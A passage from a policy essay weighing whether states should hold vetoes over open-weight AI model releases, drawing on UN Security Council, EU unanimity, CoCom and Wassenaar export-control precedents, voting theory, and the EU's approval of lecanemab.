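The analogy with the Security Council is limited in one important way, because a Council veto stops the members from acting together but leaves each state free to act alone. After Russia ended the North Korea panel, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own team to monitor the sanctions, which remained in force. In September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a new term for the experts who monitored sanctions on Iran. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026) reports that those sanctions are also still in force. The American ambassador then said that Washington would form its own panel, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. States can even go to war without the Council's authorisation, as NATO members did over Kosovo in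 1999 because they expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution.

If one member vetoed a release, a developer in another member state could not lawfully publish the model, and a group of like-minded states could not publish it without breaking the agreement. A release veto would therefore probably give its holder more power than the Council's record suggests, because the losing side would have fewer ways around it.

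The wording of the question matters just as much, because a veto preserves the default outcome. If the members must vote unanimously to allow a release, any member can keep the model private, but if they must vote unanimously to forbid it, any member can get the model published. If all five regulators in the earlier example had to vote to forbid a release, any one of them could approve it, and 41% of dangerous models would get through.

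An agreement modelled on the Security Council would probably permit releases by default, because the Council acts by ordering or forbidding things. Washington and Beijing could each veto any attempt to forbid a model from their own country. The result would be close to today's arrangement, in which the developer's own government decides.

Diplomats have used this feature deliberately. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions but contained a "snapback" clause that would restore them automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop them from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the clause, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia and China refused to accept this as lawful, and a year later they could still block the experts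 who monitored the sanctions.

The default can also be an outcome that nobody proposed. On 30 October 2026 the Council considered two drafts on its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The American draft would have kept the mission going until April 2027 and then ended it, while the Russian draft would have extended it until October 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). Russia vetoed the American draft, and the Russian one got only three votes, so the mandate expired the next day. The UN reportedly began winding the mission down on 1 November (The Rio Times, *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*).

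Sometimes a veto doesn't even leave a workable default. The UN Security Council must recommend the next Secretary-General before António Guterres's term ends on 31 December. In its tenth informal poll, on 30 November, each of the eight candidates faced opposition from at least one permanent member. The United States and Russia both opposed Rebeca Grynspan, long the favourite, for opposite reasons, according to Kommersant's *Совбез ООН в десятый раз не смог согласовать кандидатуру* (2026).

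### Hungary and the EU's unanimity rule

The European Union shows how hostage-taking works among states that cooperate closely. EU governments decide most matters, including modified crops, by qualified majority, but they need unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, admitting new members and some budget changes. Abstaining doesn't block a decision that requires unanimity, so a government that wants to block one has to vote no.

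In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic promised not to block the loan if they did not have to take part. In January, a damaged pipeline in Ukraine stopped carrying Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine blamed Russian drones, and Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs. In February, Hungary broke its promise by blocking the change to the EU budget that the loan required. Hungary and Slovakia also held up a new round of sanctions on Russia, according to the Associated Press article *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine*.

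Orbán was unusually open about the exchange. "If there is oil, there is money," he wrote on Facebook in April, quoted in Hungarian by Világgazdaság's *Hivatalos* (2026). He added that the loan placed no financial burden on Hungary. His threat was stronger because Hungary lost nothing while the loan was blocked and could wait, while Ukraine was running out of money. Other EU leaders called the move blackmail. Governments approved the loan on 23 April, after oil had begun to flow again. Orbán had lost an election eleven days earlier, and his successor had already said that he would not block the money, so it is hard to tell how much the veto achieved.

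Hungary had also held up €6.6 billion in repayments to EU countries that had sent weapons to Ukraine. *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the block lasted more than two years, until Péter Magyar's new government lifted it in June.

Magyar is much friendlier to the EU, but he kept using the veto. His government made its support for Ukraine's membership talks depend on 11 demands about the rights of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. The EU opened two more groups of negotiating topics on 13 October, after the Ukrainian parliament passed a law on education in minority languages. Hungary then blocked the last two groups on 20 and 27 October without publicly explaining why, as Adevărul's *Ungaria blochează din nou negocierile de aderare ale Ucrainei la UE* reports. Diplomats suspected the government did not want to look soft on Ukraine at home, according to Kyiv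 Independent's *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*.

Hungary withdrew that objection in November, and the ambassadors approved the step on 20 November without discussion. But all 27 governments must still agree on a common position before the talks on these topics can open, so any of them could block the process again. Hungary's objection had also held up Moldova, because the EU has so far moved the two countries forward together.

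Hungary's demands on minority rights are harder to classify than the oil dispute. How Ukraine treats its minorities is relevant to whether it should join the EU, so Hungary was at least bargaining over the matter being decided. The 2026 record contains a clear case of hostage-taking (the loan), a case between a holdout and a legitimate objection (minority rights), and a refusal that nobody outside the Hungarian government could classify (October).

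Other EU members have looked for ways around a veto rather than waiting for a friendlier government. Twenty-four of the 27 countries are paying the interest on the €90 billion loan. In late November several prime ministers also wanted to stay out of another €45 billion for Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026). A country can avoid paying for a loan by opting out, but opting out would not keep a published model from reaching it.

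### What could Washington and Beijing demand for a release?

The United States and China already trade concessions across unrelated disputes. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. Within weeks it suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. If each government could also block the other's open-weight releases, those refusals could become part of the same bargaining. The following links are hypothetical:

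| Dispute | Who might block a release | What it could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | China | Export licences for chips |
| Chinese controls on rare earths | United States | Reliable supplies |
| Tariffs | Either | Lower rates |
| Taiwan | China | Fewer American arms sales to the island |
| Chinese limits on foreign purchases of its AI companies, as in the Manus case | United States | Approval of a purchase |

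A veto would be more useful to the United States than to China. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, while the most advanced American models mostly stay on their developers' servers, where a release rule would not apply to them. The United States would therefore have more releases to block, and blocking them would also help American companies that sell access to closed models. Like Hungary with the loan, the United States could threaten a veto with little harm to itself, though American users of Chinese models would lose out.

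Vetoing a single model would not win a large concession, because the developer's home government would have to make the concession while the developer received most of the direct benefit. It is hard to imagine China changing its position on Taiwan, or the United States lifting its chip controls, to get one model published. Smaller concessions seem more plausible, such as a delayed sanction or a licence for one company.

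Delay would strengthen the position of the member that refuses. Because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, a refusal of about two months, as long as Hungary's block on the loan, would use up a good part of a model's useful life, and a six-month refusal could make the model obsolete. The Soviet Union and the West kept Italy and Hungary out of the UN for years before admitting them in 1955, but a model approved five years late would be useless to its developer.

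The risk also grows with the number of members, even if each rarely misuses its veto. Suppose each member has an unrelated grievance serious enough to block a given release 5% of the time. With five members, 23% of releases would face at least one such refusal, and with twenty, 64% would. In the earlier example, these extra refusals would cut the share of safe models that pass a five-member veto from 33% to 25%.

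### Why states might still want a veto

The permanent members would not have joined the United Nations without a veto. In 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China jointly declared that they could not be expected to take on a duty as serious as keeping the peace if they had not agreed to the decision requiring it. When smaller countries objected, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy.

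The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let any member of its Council block a decision, which often led to gridlock, and the United States never joined. The UN's founders therefore gave the veto to only five countries, mainly to keep the most powerful ones in the organization. The veto also lets each of the five stop the others from using the UN against it, which may have prevented some conflicts between them.

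An AI agreement would have a similar problem. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers whose releases matter, and neither government seems likely to let other countries outvote it on what it considers a matter of national security.

Vetoes also protect members that would bear most of the harm. If four members each gain 1 from a release and the fifth loses 10, a majority would approve it even though it does more harm than good. In the EU, governments first planned to use frozen Russian assets as collateral for the EU's loan, but Belgium, which holds most of the assets, blocked that plan. The others found another way to borrow the money. Hungary's veto may also have helped bring about Ukraine's law on minority languages, which Hungarian speakers in Ukraine could hardly have obtained by voting in Brussels.

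The best defence of holdout is that it lets a member who expects harm from a release withhold consent until it gets compensation, such as help protecting its hospitals from cyberattacks. Russia makes a related argument for the Security Council veto, which it says should force members to compromise. But the vetoes described above led to compromise only some of the time, and often after years of delay.

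A veto over approvals protects a country that a release would harm, but doesn't help a country that badly needs a model its neighbours have blocked. If members instead vote on whether to forbid a release, a veto protects the country that needs the model but not the one it would harm.

A narrower veto might keep the major powers in with fewer drawbacks. Suppose only the American and Chinese regulators, among the five in the earlier example, have a veto, and a release needs three yes votes, including both of theirs. If everyone votes honestly, 63% of safe models and 0.27% of dangerous ones would pass. Requiring any four votes would do better on both counts, with 74% and 0.046%. On error rates alone, then, the two countries should not get a veto. But they might refuse to join without one, and the choice would then be between a worse rule that covers most of the important developers and a better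 rule that covers few of them.

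## How did a veto over technology exports work in practice?

The UN and EU vetoes described above mostly concern political decisions. From 1950 to 1994, each Western government in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) could block individual sales of technology by companies in the other members' territory, which is closer to blocking a model release. CoCom aimed to keep militarily useful goods and know-how away from the Soviet Union, its allies and China.

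Seven states founded CoCom, and by 1953 it had 15 members, including almost all of NATO, West Germany and Japan. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow decisions, so every decision had to be unanimous. They also kept their meetings confidential, and some might have had to leave if CoCom had become a public issue at home.

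### Common lists, with exceptions by unanimous consent

CoCom kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members could sell some of these goods freely if they reported the sale, and others up to a fixed quantity. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive ones without the group's permission. The list of these embargoed goods grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

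When a company wanted to sell an embargoed item, its government had to ask the other members for an exception. Their representatives met every week in Paris, and any of them could block the request. They were supposed to decide within 18 days. If they did not, they automatically got two more weeks, and the requesting country could then allow further extensions a week at a time. Refusal was the default because the embargo applied until everyone agreed to lift it.

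### Members refused about one request in fifty

The Office of Technology Assessment published the results for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 (0.9%) | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 (1.2%) | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 (3.4%) | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 (2.9%) | 44 | 176 |

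Over the four years, members refused 101 of 5,322 requests, or 1.9%. That is far fewer refusals than we would expect from a 15-member veto based on the earlier calculations. If each member had independently refused 20% of harmless sales, as the invented regulators did, only 3.5% of those sales would have gone through.

The most likely explanation is that most members rarely objected. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977, and the Jamestown Foundation (2023) describes it as the most frequent user of the veto. For other countries' exports, CoCom therefore worked much like a single strict regulator. American companies made 2,241 of the requests, and by this count members refused none of them. Those requests had already passed Washington's own review, the strictest in the group, so we can't tell from these figures whether the allies would have stopped a dangerous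 American sale.

Formal refusals also understate how much trade the veto stopped. Exporters withdrew only 36 requests in 1976, but these were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of sales that members approved that year. The figures do not show why exporters withdrew requests, though some probably expected a refusal. Requests still waiting for a decision rose from 8% of the total in 1974 to 16% in 1977.

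After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). The low refusal rates of the 1970s therefore come from a period of relaxed relations and don't show how the veto always worked.

### American refusals became a commercial grievance

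The United States was also the main cause of delay. Congressional auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that several government departments had to review each one, and that some of the officials involved did not know CoCom had deadlines. American exporters waited longer too, because CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to their licence applications.

Some foreign companies and officials suspected that Washington was holding up their sales so that American firms could get in first. French officials complained that members blocked products they could not yet make themselves and changed their minds once they could. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected to a $600 million nuclear power station that a West German company planned to build in Kaliningrad, on the Soviet Baltic coast. They said the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections. The West German government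 announced in 1976 that the project would not go ahead, officially because of a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many people blamed the American objection, and some blamed the commercial interests of Westinghouse, an American reactor maker that had competed with the German company elsewhere.

The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, including on visits to Europe and Asia, and found none. This proves little, because a government with such a motive would not disclose it. But some American decisions had a commercial cost that is hard to reconcile with a commercial motive. In 1978 President Carter refused a licence for the American company Sperry-Univac to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, and a French firm got the contract. Allies took his reversal of the decision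 the following year as further proof of commercial motives.

A member that vetoes an export to block a competitor gains from the refusal itself, whereas the holdouts and hostage-takers described earlier want a concession. Its motive is harder to detect because it never has to reveal a demand. Any American refusal of a Chinese open-weight model would raise the suspicion that the United States was blocking a competitor. CoCom never resolved this suspicion, even though its members were allies and an investigation cleared the main suspect.

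### How members got around the veto

Members could openly override a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official said they had done so only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often, a government with a difficult case did not submit it to CoCom. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier fighter jets to China, for example, it dealt directly with the other governments at a high level.

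The United States also went around CoCom when it could not get unanimous agreement. In 1962 it wanted to stop allies from selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. Britain would not have agreed in CoCom, so the United States got the embargo through NATO instead. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not stop selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

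Companies could evade the rule without their government's help by misdescribing what they were selling. In the best-known case, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. The exporters told their own authorities that the equipment was simpler than it was, so the sale never went to CoCom for an exception. It became public in 1987. American officials feared that better propellers would make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track, although the submarines had already been getting quieter before the machines arrived. In 1988 the US Congress barred the two companies most directly involved from selling to the United States for three years, and their parent companies from federal contracts for the same period.

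The other members' vetoes were useless in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case because nobody asked for their consent. Members of an AI agreement would have an advantage over CoCom's, since a developer can send every regulator an exact copy of the weights, and each can run its own tests instead of relying on a description. Some smaller CoCom countries had to ask domestic companies to assess other countries' applications, which raised fears that those governments were passing on commercial secrets. That would matter less for weights that the developer intends to publish, but if a copy leaked during the review, the weights would be public whatever the members decided.

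An agreement on open-weight releases could not safely copy CoCom's national interest exception. A dozen overrides in 30 years did little harm to CoCom because each usually meant a limited sale to a known buyer, whereas a single override for a dangerous model would release it everywhere, permanently.

### One objection could also keep an old control in place

CoCom members had to agree unanimously to add or remove items on the export control lists. The National Academies panel thought unanimity was essential for adding items but "an unnecessary obstacle" to removing them. If one member insisted on keeping a control that the others considered pointless, the others would accept it officially but enforce it loosely, which weakened respect for the other controls too. The panel suggested letting members remove items without full agreement and adding a "sunset" clause, under which some controls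 would lapse at the next review unless members agreed to renew them.

A release agreement would face the same problem sooner. Members would need a list or threshold to decide which models need clearance, and ordinary models would soon pass a threshold meant for the most advanced ones. If changing it required unanimity, one member could keep routine models under review for years, or stop the others from covering a danger that the original list had missed. CoCom members took ten years to agree on which computers to deny the Soviet military. A sunset clause would make old thresholds lapse, but a member could then refuse to renew one that still mattered, so the clause would be safer for models whose capabilities are already widely available.

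### Wassenaar gave up the veto over sales

Support for CoCom's strict controls weakened as the Soviet threat declined. By 1990 many Europeans wanted shorter lists of controlled goods, and that May the United States proposed cutting them to a "core list". CoCom closed in March 1994 and was replaced in 1996 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among governments to coordinate controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It began with 33 states and now has 42, according to the *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), who heads its secretariat. Russia is a member, but China is not.

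The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) kept common lists, which members had to agree on by consensus. It abolished the veto over individual sales, making each decision the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state. Members tell each other when they refuse a licence, but other members may still approve a similar sale. For more sensitive dual-use goods, a member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the last three years must notify all members, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60.

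Governments learn from the notice when another member is undercutting them, and they can object before the next sale. Notice after 30 days would be too late for an open-weight release, so members would have to announce an intended approval in advance and then wait, as in the adapted medicines procedure. The other members could object during the wait, but under Wassenaar's rule the approving state would still decide alone, and its approval would count for all of them.

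### Consensus with Russia inside

CoCom's members could control a technology without the Soviet Union's consent because it was not a member. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, so the others need its consent, even though most of them have tried to keep technology from it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In 2025 Russia vetoed several proposed additions to the control lists, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Outsiders learn about such vetoes second-hand because the members' exchanges are confidential. Even the European Commission, in a 2024 white paper, referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

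Consensus still works for less contested items. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the entries on lasers and imaging sensors and removed some underwater cameras and lights at their December 2025 meeting. In the EU's version of the changes, many of the revisions loosen controls. For example, the power above which one common type of industrial laser needs a licence doubled to 2 kilowatts. The Australia Group, a similar body for chemical and biological goods, tightened its controls on machines that build DNA, which now cover those that make chains longer than 500 units instead of 1,500. SIPRI notes that the Australia Group is the only one of the four main export control groups without Russia. The two groups control technologies that are too different for this to prove that Russia's absence explains the different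 outcomes.

The other members cannot expel Russia. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and that expelling a member would need all 42 votes, including Russia's. Russia may also be keeping out new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Russia is blocking Montenegro, which has had poor relations with Moscow since it joined NATO. The claim is thinly sourced, and the Russian embassy did not respond when Radio Free Europe asked about it, but the rules would allow Russia to do this.

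An AI agreement that gave every member a veto over its rules would carry the same risk. Members could keep updating the rules only while relations stayed good enough, and they could not remove a member that turned hostile.

### Controls adopted outside the blocked forum

Since 2024, many Wassenaar members have controlled the blocked technologies under their own laws. France introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chips in February 2024, followed by Britain in March and Canada in June. In September the United States added its own controls and created a licence exception to reward countries that adopt equivalent ones. Eleven countries had introduced or announced similar controls, and the exception allowed American companies to export some or all of 24 technologies to them. The CSIS essay calls this a de facto multilateral regime.

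The European Commission can add items to the common EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties, and Russia was preventing Wassenaar from adopting any. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that in May 2024 EU ministers and the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, backed work on a way around the block. Member states eventually got around it in May 2025 by confirming that they had accepted the commitments themselves, outside Wassenaar's consensus decisions. That September, the Commission adopted a list that included quantum computers and very powerful chips.

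They repeated the procedure in April 2026. The resulting controls took effect on 20 November and cover more data-centre chips and more chipmaking equipment, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Norway, which is outside the EU, will probably copy them, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

These states could act alone because Russia's veto only blocked additions to the common list. Each government still decided what its own companies could export, just as governments could keep monitoring sanctions after a veto in the Security Council. But when states act alone, companies have to follow several lists that do not quite match, and Dombrovskis warned that within the EU a company could move goods to a member state with weaker controls and export them from there.

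An export veto also depends on the cooperating states having most of the suppliers. Countries that make the most advanced chip-making equipment, including the Netherlands and Japan, adopted controls. If the same group agreed to restrict open-weight releases, developers in China could still publish unless Beijing stopped them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint, because controlling them would make it harder to train the next model or to run a published one on a large scale.

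### Rivals would have less reason to accept a refusal

CoCom's record is the best evidence that states can accept vetoes over each other's technology exports for decades. But its members had two reasons to accept refusals, neither of which would apply to the United States and China.

The members shared an adversary. A refused sale cost an ally's company some money, but it also kept the product from a country that all the members feared. The National Academies panel found that members often disagreed about which goods to control but had no major disagreement about the principle of controlling exports. But if Washington blocked a Chinese model, the loss would fall on China, whose consent the agreement needed. Chinese officials would have good reason to see the refusal as an attempt to hold China back, whatever the test results were.

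CoCom's Western European members also depended on the United States. In 1949 Western Europe received about $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, a US law, provided for ending aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Washington never cut off aid under the act, partly because it could treat a CoCom exception as grounds for continuing it. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American leverage kept shrinking afterwards.

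CoCom lasted almost 40 years after that, so the shared threat probably mattered more than American money. CoCom closed soon after the Cold War ended, which supports this reading. But the United States was by far the most committed member throughout, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought American interest held the group together. The United States and China have neither a common enemy nor a dominant partner. They might come to share another fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. A veto limited to models that posed such a danger would be closer to CoCom's weapons list, which members rarely disputed, than to its industrial list, which they argued over for decades.

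The United States doubted that its allies' controls would hold, even though they shared an adversary, so it required foreign companies to get American permission before reselling American products, including from one allied country to another. Many of those companies ignored the requirement, and their governments saw it as an insult to their sovereignty. Rivals would trust each other less than these allies did, so they would want more inspection of each other's developers, and both would find that harder to allow.

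## When does a joint body decide better, and how many votes should it need?

Rivals without a shared enemy have little reason to put up with each other's vetoes, so they would have to settle on a number of votes between one and all. The best-threshold formula given earlier finds that number by treating each vote as evidence about whether a model is dangerous, and assumes all members want the same thing. Two economic theories instead assume that members have different interests.

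### Being outvoted is costly, and so is reaching agreement

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the first theory in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, in a chapter available online as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person who has to accept a voting rule before knowing which decisions the group will face. That person expects two kinds of cost:

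- External costs come from decisions that the group takes against the person's interests. They are highest when any single member can act for the group, and they fall to zero under unanimity, because the person can then block anything harmful.
- Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of the agreements that members never reach. They stay low while the group can turn to someone else if a member asks for too much, and they climb steeply near unanimity, where the group needs everyone.

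The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock drew the two cost curves without numbers, so this example uses invented ones to show how the sum behaves. Suppose a group has ten members and a decision needs *k* votes. Being outvoted costs 100(1 − *k*/10)², and reaching agreement costs 4*k*/(11 − *k*).

| Votes needed, out of ten | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
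|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.4 | 81.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Eight votes are best with these figures. If being outvoted were ten times as bad, nine would be best, and if it were a tenth as bad, five would be.

With open-weight releases, a member bears an external cost when the others publish a model that harms it. If the others block a model it wanted, its loss counts as a decision-making cost, because the members failed to reach an agreement.

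Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, considering 51% of the votes not much better than 49%. They thought a group should use different voting rules for different decisions, requiring near-unanimity when a decision could severely harm someone. The EU similarly varies its procedure by type of drug, leaving most generic drugs to recognition between countries and sending new biological drugs to a joint body. Buchanan and Tullock also argued that fewer votes are enough when decisions apply to everyone alike, because a majority then cannot easily single out a victim. A joint body that set one capability limit for all open-weight models would therefore need fewer votes than one that voted on each developer's release separately.

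The theory depends on members not knowing which side they will usually be on. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that it has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable. The United States and China can already predict that more releases would be Chinese than American, so Beijing would want a low approval threshold and Washington a high one. They might find it somewhat easier to agree on a rule for models that nobody can build yet.

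### Weitzman's answer to the free driver

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman studies solar geoengineering, the example that Bostrom and colleagues used for the unilateralist's curse. He contrasts free riders, who pay too little for something everyone wants, with a "free driver", who can cheaply impose something on everyone when some want more of it and others less. Cooling the planet with reflective particles might cost about $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford. Publishing a finished AI model costs almost nothing, but few countries have a developer able to train a powerful one.

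Weitzman derives his voting rule in four steps:

1. Each country has a preferred level of the activity. If the actual level is too high, each citizen loses λ for every unit of excess. If it is too low, each loses 1 − λ for every unit of shortfall. If too much is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4.
2. Without an agreement, the country that wants the most sets the level, and everyone else gets more than they want.
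3. Now raise the level from zero in small steps. Each step costs λ to everyone who already has enough and gives 1 − λ to everyone who wants more. If *F* is the share of people who already have enough, the step is worth taking as long as λ*F* < (1 − λ)(1 − *F*), which simplifies to 1 − *F* > λ.
4. Total losses are therefore lowest when the share of people who want more has fallen to λ. Voters will arrive at this level if a proposal to raise it needs a share λ of the votes and a proposal to lower it needs only 1 − λ.

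If λ, the share of votes needed to raise the level, is 1/2, the rule is ordinary majority voting. Weitzman proposed 3/4 for geoengineering, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. Under that rule, three quarters of the votes could raise the level of geoengineering and one quarter could lower it.

For open-weight models, the level could be the capability up to which developers may publish. Suppose ten members of equal size prefer limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and too high a limit is three times as bad as too low a one. The rules then give these results:

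| Votes needed to raise the limit | Resulting limit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 10 | 33.75 |
| More than half | 5 | 11.25 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 9.25 |
| All members | 1 | 11.25 |

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single release. If each opponent would lose *r* times as much as each supporter would gain, the release does more good than harm when the share in favour is above *r*/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 75% if *r* is 3, 91% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 100.

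These thresholds are much higher than the earlier ones. When a dangerous release did 100 times as much harm as a safe one did good, three votes out of five were enough if only one model in ten was dangerous. The earlier members disagreed about facts, so four good test results were strong evidence that a fifth, bad one was wrong. Weitzman's members disagree because the same outcome affects them differently. If a country refuses a model because its own hospitals are easy targets, the approval of four others doesn't reduce its losses. A joint body can therefore use a moderate threshold when its members disagree about what a model can do, but it needs a supermajority, or some way to compensate the losers, when they disagree about who will bear the harm.

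Weitzman assumed that every citizen's losses rise at the same rates, which he admitted was a very strong assumption without a strong foundation. Counting votes equally would not account for one member losing ten times as much as the others. His rule for lowering the level also works better for particles than for model weights. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C for a year or two before temperatures returned to their earlier level, so an assembly that regretted spraying could stop and wait. A quarter of the members of an AI agreement could stop further releases but not recall earlier ones, which is a reason to set λ higher for weights.

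Weitzman also pointed out that very few international votes have bound the states that lost them. The EU's joint approval of medicines is one of the exceptions.

### How the EU approves a drug for everyone

The EU's centralised procedure, governed by Regulation 726/2004, leads to a single authorisation for a medicine in all member states. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use does the scientific work and also hears disputes under mutual recognition. The European Medicines Agency's *CHMP members* lists a chair, one member from each EU state, one from each participating non-EU state and up to five experts recruited by the committee for their specialist knowledge. Members serve renewable three-year terms. According to EUPATI's guide for patients, *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, the participating non-EU states are Iceland and Norway, and each member is supported by a team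 of assessors in the national agency. Governments may not give their members instructions that conflict with the committee's tasks.

An application goes through these stages:

1. Two members lead the assessment. They report to the committee, which sends the company questions and may consult outside experts.
2. The chair looks for consensus. If there is none, the committee votes, and under the European Medicines Agency's voting guidance an opinion needs an absolute majority. The rules of procedure from the European Medicines Agency define this, for the election of the chair, as more than half of all members eligible to vote. An absent member therefore makes a majority harder to reach, just as an opponent does. The members who lose the vote can set out their reasons in the published opinion.
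3. If the committee recommends refusal, the company has 15 days to ask for a re-examination.
4. The European Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the national governments vote on it by qualified majority. If they reach no result, an appeal committee of government representatives votes again. If that fails too, the Commission can adopt or reject the draft itself.

At its July 2024 meeting, the committee recommended 14 medicines and refused lecanemab (Eckford, 2024, *CHMP meeting highlights*). One month's results are not enough to tell how often it rejects applications.

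### Lecanemab: refused, then approved

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes deposits of the protein amyloid beta from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. The Japanese company Eisai applied in January 2023, and the procedure took 27 months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2023 | Eisai applies |
| 25 July 2024 | The scientific committee recommends refusal |
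| 14 November 2024 | After re-examination, a majority recommends approval for fewer patients |
| 24 February 2025 | The committee considers new safety information and keeps its opinion |
| 21 March 2025 | Governments vote without a qualified majority |
| 7 April 2025 | The appeal committee also fails to reach one |
| 15 April 2025 | Eisai and its partner Biogen announce the Commission's authorisation |

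The refusal was a judgement about a small benefit and an uncommon but serious risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) reports that in a trial of 1,795 people, symptoms worsened over 18 months by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale in patients taking the drug and by 1.66 in those taking a placebo. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of the patients who took the drug and small bleeds in 16.9%. Most of them had no symptoms from the swelling or bleeds, but some became seriously ill.

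Eisai then proposed excluding patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who were at the highest risk. Without the 274 trial participants in this group, the rate of swelling fell to 8.9% and that of small bleeds to 12.9%, while the benefit stayed about the same. The committee changed its recommendation, on condition that patients have regular brain scans, a controlled access programme limits the drug to eligible patients, and the company follows up everyone treated.

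Sixteen members signed a dissent, published in the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024). They argued that the approval rested on a single trial that showed a benefit of doubtful importance to patients, and that the safeguards could not fully prevent deaths from bleeding in the brain. The signers included both of the original lead assessors and one of the two new ones the committee had appointed for the re-examination, so the majority overruled three of the four people who had led the work.

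A committee of this composition has at most 35 members, so no more than 19 can have supported approval. Under a three-quarters rule, lecanemab would have stayed off the market. More testing might not have changed many votes, because both sides relied on the same trial and disagreed about how much risk a modest benefit could justify. Regulators in the United States, Japan, China and the United Kingdom had already approved the drug, but that does not prove the dissenters wrong, since those regulators may have weighed the risk differently.

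Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patient associations that campaigned for the drug, stressed that the committee reaffirmed its opinion by consensus in February. But the committee was then deciding whether new safety information should change the opinion, and a member who had voted no could agree that the new information gave no reason to change it.

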